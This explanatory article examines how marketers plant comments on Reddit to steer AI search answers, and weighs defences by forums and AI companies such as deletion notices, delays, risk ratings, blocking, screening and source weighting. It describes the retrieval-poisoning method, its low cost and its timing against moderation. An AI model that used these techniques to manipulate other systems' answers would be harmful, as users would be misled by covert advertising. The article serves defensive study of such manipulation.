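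Hal Triedman, one of the Cornell researchers, made a broader version of this argument to 404 Media, warning that measures become "increasingly disruptive and radical" the further a site goes in verifying that posters are human. He mentioned biometric checks before each comment and limits on pasted text as options, but said he wasn't advocating them. A limit on pasting, for example, would inconvenience people who draft long answers in another program, yet anyone can retype a 13-word plug in a few seconds.

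### Asking people to disclose

A forum can address hidden interests directly with a disclosure rule, which might require members to say if they own, work for or have received something from a business they recommend. Like the FTC's standard, such a rule allows people with a connection to post as long as the connection is visible.

Reddit has several labels that can support such a rule. It introduced verified profiles for brands, publishers and creators in late 2025, and its plan for automated accounts gives permitted bots an "[App]" label. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that these labels were to appear on account profiles from March 31. Both help honest organizations identify themselves, but companies that want to pose as customers and spammers who run bots won't sign up for them.

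Suppose 200 of a forum's 10,000 comments are planted by people who hide a connection to what they discuss, and a new rule persuades those behind 100 of the comments to disclose it. Planted comments then make up about 1% of the 9,900 comments without a disclosure, down from 2%. This is an improvement, but the 100 still undisclosed come from the people least willing to comply, and an AI system can repeat their comments as easily as before.

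If a forum deletes all business owners' recommendations of their own businesses, even those that disclose the connection, owners who want to be read have a reason to hide it. Allowing clearly labelled recommendations gives them more reason to be honest, though the forum may then fill up with advertising. A forum could limit the advertising by letting owners answer questions about their business but not start threads about it.

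Wikipedia has more experience with paid contributors than Reddit does. Since June 2014, the terms of use of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, have required people who are paid for their edits to name their employer, their client and any other relevant affiliation. They can do this on their user page, on the article's discussion page or in the note that accompanies an edit. Wikipedia's guidelines also ask them to suggest changes on the discussion page and let an unpaid volunteer decide.

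The rule helps companies that want to correct an article openly, and it gives editors a clear reason to block those who hide. But it didn't stop a large operation that editors named Orangemoody. In August 2015, more than a year after the rule took effect, editors blocked 381 accounts for undisclosed paid editing and deleted 210 articles. Some of the businesses involved had been asked for money to protect articles about them. Editors found the network by tracing links between accounts, the same kind of evidence that Reddit uses against bots.

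Orangemoody shows that people broke the rule on a large scale, but nobody can calculate how often paid editors obey it without knowing how many stay hidden. Wikipedia articles are also supposed to rest on published sources, so a volunteer can remove unsupported praise without finding out who wrote it. Advice forums lack this defense. On r/austinfood, "best tacos I've had in this city" needs no source, and asking for one would end most of the conversation.

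### The measures compared

The table assumes that the paid human has a well-aged account and that the owner uses the one he has had for six years.

| Measure | Bot network | Paid human | Owner posting once | Honest customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly thread for a subject | Can post in the weekly thread and in old threads | Same as the bot network | Can post in the weekly thread | Can't start a thread on the subject |
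| Minimum account age or karma | Has to buy or prepare accounts | Passes | Passes | Has to wait if new |
| Approval queue | Stopped if the posts look alike | Usually passes | Passes | Waits, and may face a wrongful refusal |
| Passkey check on flagged accounts | Stopped unless a person helps | Passes | Probably never faces the check | Seldom faces it, but a mistake can cost the account |
| One account per person | Needs a different person for almost every account | Passes, but has trouble returning after a ban | Passes | Needs a credential and may lose a private second account |
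| Proof of purchase | Needs a product or forged receipt for each account | Passes if the client supplies the product | Passes | Shut out without proof |
| Disclosure rule | Ignores it | Passes by staying silent | Passes by staying silent | Has nothing to disclose |

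## What can be changed between the forum and the AI system

A restaurant owner with an old account can meet every condition a forum sets for posting. But his comment can't change an AI answer until a search engine or a paying licensee copies it, an AI system retrieves the copy, and a model uses it. Reddit controls part of that process and the AI company controls the rest, so either could reduce a planted comment's influence even if no moderator recognized it.

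### Why removal can come too late

When a moderator removes a comment, it disappears from Reddit, but search engines and AI companies may still have copies. Let c be the number of days before a search engine copies the comment, m the number of days before a moderator removes it, and r the number of days the search engine then needs to update its copy. The comment is available to AI systems for

0 days if m < c, and m − c + r days if m ≥ c

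Suppose a search engine copies a post after one day (c) and takes 14 days to drop the copy once the forum deletes the post (r). A moderator who deletes the post within hours prevents all the exposure. Deleting it after two days leaves 15 days of exposure, and deleting it after three days leaves 16. Once the search engine has its copy, moderating a day sooner prevents only one day of exposure.

The 14 days are a guess, but there is some evidence from OtterlyAI's four banned subreddits. In Tousseyn's chart, their daily citations declined gradually after the ban around June 22, 2026, and stopped around August 8, almost seven weeks later. ChatGPT changed how it searches on the day the citations stopped, so they might otherwise have lasted longer. The effect of a single removed comment could also last longer than that of a banned subreddit, because the thread stays online and a crawler has to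 read the page again to detect that the comment is gone.

Marketers can also replace what moderators remove. Shanzila Ahmed told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by The Star, that her agency keeps posting on Reddit for this reason. With the delays assumed above, a marketer who posts one comment every two weeks always has a copy in the index, even if moderators find every comment on day two. At the 20 cents per comment that one seller charged in November 2026, a year of these comments costs about $5.

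### What Reddit's licenses require

Reddit's May 2024 policy already prohibits companies that license its data from using posts or comments that are no longer on the site, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). Data Phoenix adds that these companies must respect both users' removal requests and Reddit's own removal of content that breaks its rules.

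Licensees must use software that Reddit calls the Compliance API, which notifies them when users delete posts or comments, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*. PPC Land describes the notices as automatic. Reddit described the software in a 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

This is the one measure on outgoing data that clearly exists, but it may not cover most planted comments. The lawsuit describes notices about what users delete, whereas a planted comment usually disappears because a moderator or Reddit's staff removed it. The policy covers removals under Reddit's sitewide rules, but a volunteer moderator might remove a planted comment under a subreddit's own ban on advertising. Volunteers make more than half of all removals, so the measure would miss many removed comments if licensees didn't have to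 act on volunteers' removals. Its effect also depends on how quickly licensees have to act, and press accounts of the policy give no deadline.

Text that reaches an AI company without a license is harder to control. Reddit has sued Perplexity and three data companies, alleging that the data companies collect Reddit text from Google's search results and resell it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*. Reddit also alleges that Anthropic's bots accessed its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic had said they would stop. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic disagreed with the claims and promised to defend itself "vigorously".

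AI systems can easily get Reddit text outside the licenses. Reddit blocked the Cornell agents' direct requests, but they still got snippets of its threads from Serper, a service that supplies Google's search results. A deletion notice sent to licensees would not have reached the agents. Even OpenAI, a licensee, may get Reddit text this way. According to the analyst Kevin Indig, whom Southern cites, it buys search results from outside providers.

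### Delaying or rating comments before they leave Reddit

Reddit could show each new comment to the forum's readers immediately but withhold it from AI companies for a week. This proposal would be less disruptive than an approval queue, which makes readers wait too. If moderators removed 50% of planted comments within a week and another 10% later, the delay would keep the first 50% from AI systems. Comments still up after a week, such as the restaurant owner's, would reach those systems a week late.

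The delay would make some honest posts, such as a warning about an internet outage, arrive too late to be useful, but it would also protect people who regret posting. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) shows that users of three popular advice subreddits delete about half of their own submissions, most within the first day or week. With a delay, many of those posts would never reach an AI company. Relying on others to delete their copies works less well. Reagle's *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* describes how Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit, had trouble keeping up with deletion requests, and how some people used it to find deleted messages.

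Delaying only the licensed data wouldn't stop a search engine from copying the public page, so Reddit would also have to hide new comments from crawlers. Google lets site owners mark a passage to keep it out of search snippets, and Reddit could try marking recent comments this way. But a company that scrapes the page directly could ignore the mark.

Reddit could also send AI companies information about the author with each comment. Its interface for developers already provides a comment's score and the author's username, but only Reddit's staff can see the better evidence of manipulation, such as shared devices and accounts that vote together. They could combine this evidence into a single risk rating and share it without revealing anybody's device or location.

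A rating would be useful when the evidence is too weak to justify removal. If Reddit thinks there is a 30% chance that an account belongs to a campaign, it could leave the comment up and let AI systems ignore it. An honest author rated wrongly would keep her readers, so the mistake would harm her less than a wrongful removal. But she might never learn that AI systems were ignoring her, in which case she couldn't appeal. Marketers could test which of their accounts still got cited and use those. A rating also wouldn't identify the restaurant owner, whose account looks ordinary even to Reddit's staff.

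### What happened with nofollow

The closest precedent is nofollow, a label Google introduced in 2005 to stop links in comments from raising the ranking of the pages they point to. It was attractive partly because it worked before anybody moderated the comment. A reader commenting on van Kesteren (2005) called it "some sort of first-aid" for sites that publish comments without checking them, because a spammer would gain nothing even if Google copied the link before the owner deleted it.

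The plan needed blogging services to add the label, and many agreed. eWeek reported that TypePad had begun supporting it, that LiveJournal would follow within days, and that Microsoft intended to add it to MSN Spaces. Google also listed WordPress and Flickr among the backers. The programmer Simon Willison was optimistic that wide adoption could help, but in *rel="nofollow"* (Willison, 2005) he also passed on Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers wouldn't care and would keep posting in the hope of finding an undefended site.

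Pilgrim was right that the spam would continue. In 2014, Search Engine Roundtable quoted a webmaster who had found thousands of spam comments on a WordPress site, all with the label. Google eventually closed comments on its webmaster blog, where most of them were off-topic or spam, according to Search Engine Land.

The label may still have had an effect. Nobody knows how much spam there would have been without it, and Search Engine Roundtable suggested there might have been ten times as much. The amount of spam is also a poor measure of whether Google's rankings were safer. A labeled link earned no credit however often a spammer posted it, so the label may have protected Google's users while doing little for blog readers.

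An equivalent for AI would be to label comments that AI systems should not use in their answers. Marketers would probably keep posting, as the spammers did, because comments are cheap. If the label reduced a comment's value by 95%, a 20-cent comment previously worth more than $4 would still pay for itself. The comment could also still persuade people who read the thread.

Deciding which comments to label is harder. Blog software could label every link because a comment without ranking credit was still useful to its readers. This slightly disadvantaged honest commenters, and the webmaster quoted in 2014 complained that it had become almost impossible to get a genuine link that counted. Labeling every Reddit comment would remove all the site's honest advice from AI answers, while labeling only suspicious comments would require someone to identify them first.

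Manic (2026) predicts in *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm* that planting comments on Reddit will stop working, as link farms did after Google's Penguin update in 2012. It could stop working for large campaigns, which leave patterns that Google or OpenAI can find. It is less likely to stop working for the restaurant owner, since one comment doesn't form a pattern.

### Dropping or screening forum text

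An AI company can exclude forum comments without Reddit's help. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Co-STORM by blocking eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and Quora, and repeating all 176 questions. Co-STORM used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. It didn't search more to replace the blocked sources.

A language model then rated the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average fell about 1%, from 4.30 to 4.26. Zhang and colleagues still conclude in their abstract that blocking harms quality. They explain that the ratings mostly reflect how well the agent's language model combines its sources, and that their measure of source diversity partly misses distinctive features of forum posts, such as first-person stories.

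Those are fair criticisms of the measures, but they show only that the harm to answer quality from blocking is unknown, not that it is high. A more convincing test would use questions on which forums have an advantage, such as which part of a dishwasher breaks first, and ask repair technicians to judge the answers. It would also include the other agents. Blocking could harm OmniThink's answers more, because the agent retrieves only about six pages per question and nearly a quarter of them are user-generated.

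Blocking eight sites also leaves marketers free to plant posts on smaller forums and personal blogs, and a company can publish praise on a site it owns. The answers would lose the honest advice on Reddit, and some of the marketing would move to sites that aren't blocked.

A narrower option is to have a language model check each retrieved snippet for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking every page would increase an agent's language model calls by 33–61%. Checking only user-generated pages seems practical, since it would add 7–11%, or about two extra calls per question for Co-STORM.

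Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. Zhang and colleagues reported what this check costs but didn't measure how many planted comments it would catch. A model that sees only a snippet can't tell whether the owner or a diner wrote it, however many calls the company pays for. It might do better if it also received Reddit's risk rating.

Comparing a finished report with a clean one doesn't expose poisoning either, since the planted name changes little else in the text. An AI company also wouldn't have a clean report to compare against, because it would need to know which pages to leave out to make one.

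A company could instead leave out one page at a time and see which recommendations disappear. This would require 12 or 13 extra reports per question for Co-STORM. Counting how many pages support each recommendation would take much less computation, and the company could require at least two. But a marketer can plant two comments, and Chen and colleagues found that adding sources made invented products more persuasive when the sources seemed independent. The rule would also exclude an honest diner's recommendation of a new taco stand if no one else had reviewed it yet.

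AI companies could also change how their systems describe the evidence. In the Cornell simulation, the AI report called a restaurant "highly recommended" on the basis of one planted sentence. If the report had attributed the praise to one Reddit commenter, the user could have decided how much to trust it. Attribution wouldn't stop the planted comment from reaching the user, but it would prevent one person's opinion from looking like a consensus, and it wouldn't exclude any honest posts.

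### Giving forum text less weight

Between using forum text freely and blocking it, an AI company can give it less weight. If each source i has a credibility weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, the support for a recommendation is

support = Σ wᵢ

where the sum runs over the independent sources that make the recommendation. Suppose a newspaper review has a weight of 1, a Reddit comment has a weight of 0.2, and the AI system includes only restaurants with support of at least 1. One review is enough, but it takes five Reddit comments. A marketer has to plant five comments, which is more expensive and easier to detect. A good restaurant that no newspaper has reviewed needs five honest fans.

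Weighting is most useful where reliable alternatives exist. When asked about the safety of a prescription drug, a system can prefer a regulator's page to an anonymous testimonial. There is no equivalent official source for recommending tacos. The research peptides in the Cornell team's supplement test are a difficult case in between, because a bad recommendation could injure someone but there is little formal evidence to prefer.

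Giving all of Reddit a lower weight reduces the diner's influence as much as the owner's. To tell them apart, the system would need to rate individual accounts, and for that it would again need Reddit's private evidence.

ChatGPT may already be moving towards more authoritative sources. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that government health, research and regulator sites rose in ChatGPT's American citation rankings in the fall of 2026, while sites that publish explainers fell. It isn't clear from the rankings whether OpenAI assigns credibility weights, or whether the answers improved. Southern also reports that most answers to logged-out free users didn't involve a search. A newly planted comment can't affect those answers through retrieval.

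The table lists the measures and their status.

| Measure | Who would do it | Status | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify licensees of deletions | Reddit | Exists, at least for users' own deletions | Copies in search indexes or with scrapers |
| Delay new comments | Reddit | Proposal | Planted comments that nobody finds in time |
| Send a risk rating with each comment | Reddit | Proposal | One comment from an ordinary account |
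| Block user-generated content | AI company | Zhang and colleagues tested it on one agent | Planted text on other sites |
| Screen each snippet | AI company | Cost estimated, accuracy unmeasured | Text that reads like an honest post |
| Give forums less weight | AI company | Possible shift towards official sources in ChatGPT | Planted text on subjects that only forums cover |

### The August 2026 fall in ChatGPT's Reddit citations

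In August 2026, ChatGPT began citing Reddit much less. Tousseyn reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations in the United States fell from 4.01% to 0.44%. Some of Tousseyn's other figures are inconsistent, so these need checking against other data.

Promptwatch, a competitor of OtterlyAI, found almost the same thing. According to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), Reddit averaged 3.83% of ChatGPT Search citations from July 18 to August 7 and 0.52% from August 14 to 17. Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) compared two weekly snapshots covering ten industries and also found a steep fall.

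| Who measured | AI system | Fall in Reddit's share or citations |
|---|---|---|
| Tousseyn | ChatGPT, United States | 89% |
| Promptwatch, reported by Axios | ChatGPT Search | 86.4% |
| Brandlight | ChatGPT, August 9 to 16 | 88.9% |
| Promptwatch, reported by Axios | Google's AI Mode | 31% |
| Promptwatch, reported by Axios | Google's AI Overviews | 11% |

Promptwatch warned that it couldn't rule out a fault in its data collection. The agreement among three companies makes that less likely, though they could all have the same fault if they collect answers in similar ways. Tousseyn notes that ChatGPT's total citations rose at the same time, which would lower Reddit's share even if nothing else changed. But the total would have had to grow ninefold to explain the whole fall.

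Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT still cites Reddit often. The summary of Ong's (2025) ranking, *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*, names Reddit first. The ranking was updated in November, but the summary may predate the fall in citations. A Reddit spokesperson told Gizmodo that other reports still placed the site among the most cited. Mohanadasan argues that the fall depends on the question, since ChatGPT still searches some subreddits by name.

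The cause of the fall is less certain. On August 8, Promptwatch saw the share of ChatGPT's background searches restricted to a single website jump from 0.37% to 16.8%. In *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, Willison (2026) links the change to the release of GPT-5.6 and considers Promptwatch's reports a credible source of hints about design changes. Gizmodo blamed the restricted searches for Reddit's losses and wrote that ChatGPT no longer started from the open web.

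Promptwatch's own numbers make that explanation doubtful. ChatGPT's background searches also rose from about 1.08 to 1.83 per answer, so unrestricted searches of the open web increased from roughly 1.08 to 1.52 per answer. Southern also objects that Reddit's share fell in two steps, and the larger one came on August 14, six days after the change. OpenAI told journalists that it sets no fixed level of visibility for any site and that ChatGPT still cites Reddit, according to a second-hand account from the marketing agency Something Inc.

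Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations had fallen before, from roughly 10% to about 2% in September 2025, according to Klonick and DiResta's *Invisible Source Skew* (2026). Many observers blamed Google, which had just stopped letting automated tools request 100 search results at once. Semrush thought this couldn't explain the whole decline and suggested that ChatGPT might also have rebalanced its sources.

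Whatever happened in August probably reduced the reach of planted Reddit comments in ChatGPT more than any subreddit's rules could, but it reduced the reach of honest comments too. If 2% of the Reddit comments ChatGPT used were planted, and it dropped 89% of all those comments at random, about 2% of the rest would still be planted. Citations also measure only part of Reddit's influence. *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* points out that a model may have learned from Reddit during training and can still recommend brands based on what it learned.

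Marketers responded by planning to use more sites. Steve Rubel of the public relations firm Burson told Axios that brands should be active on many channels, because citations would rise on some and fall on others. Tousseyn gives similar advice. Planted posts could therefore move to forums with fewer moderators than Reddit.

Klonick and DiResta object to how little the public can see of such changes, though they don't argue that this one was malicious or even wrong. An AI company can sharply reduce its use of a huge archive of human conversation without telling the people who rely on its answers. A subreddit that bans a subject at least announces its rule, and members can argue with the moderators about it.

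### Who should be responsible?

Tingwei Zhang considers planted text mainly a problem for AI companies. The best argument for this is that an AI company chooses which pages to retrieve, how much weight to give them and how confidently to word the answer. It can change all three for millions of users without deleting anybody's comment. It also earns money from the answers and, as Zhang told 404 Media, is harmed by embarrassing ones. But it can't solve the problem alone, because it doesn't know who wrote a comment or which accounts share a phone.

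Hal Triedman, Zhang's co-author, called the problem "societal-level." He said that AI systems "export their trust" to the moderation of sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, while companies put those sites under increasing strain. No single firm created that arrangement. The brands that pay for planted comments are also responsible, and neither Reddit nor OpenAI can make an entire marketing industry honest. Calling the problem societal, however, doesn't help anyone decide what to do first.

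Reddit told 404 Media that it has spent 20 years detecting manipulated content and inauthentic accounts. It has a strong claim to competence, because only Reddit holds the account and vote records, and it can remove a campaign before it reaches any AI system. It also warns marketers that trying to influence chatbots can backfire when users notice. But its experience is mostly with campaigns, and it sells the same conversations to AI companies. Klonick and DiResta put its deals with Google and OpenAI at a reported $60 million to $70 million each. Reddit should accept some responsibility for whether the opinions it sells access to are genuine.

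Investigators can catch people whom moderators can't identify, because they can demand contracts and payment records. In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and reviews that hide an incentive. It also requires businesses that publish consumer reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps against such reviews, and the competition regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The act defines a review broadly enough that a Reddit recommendation might count, though the duty is easier to apply to a site built for reviews. The steps required would also depend on what the site could have detected, and nobody can reasonably expect Reddit to detect the restaurant owner.

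A German court has ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews show, 404 Media reported in June 2026. Liability gives the company that writes the answer a reason to check it. It is easiest to justify when an answer makes a false statement that harms someone. It would help less with an answer naming the best tacos in Austin, which is an opinion and may even be a fair one. Strict liability could also lead AI companies to stop using forums, which would remove honest advice along with planted advice.

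These arguments can obscure how much of the work volunteers now do. Google's $60 million a year equals about $1,000 for each of the 60,000 moderators active on an average day in late 2023, but moderators are unpaid. In 2005, *New nofollow tag cheers bloggers, but fails blogs?* made a similar complaint, that search engines had asked website owners "to police the internet for them". Those owners' software could at least add the nofollow label automatically, whereas a moderator of r/biohackers has to read the threads.

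AI companies could make moderation easier by telling moderators which threads their systems retrieve most often. Marketers already pay for tools that estimate this, while volunteer moderators have to guess which of a thousand old threads someone might try to plant comments in. If they had a list of the 20 threads retrieved most often, they could check those first. The list would have to stay private, because marketers would want it just as much.
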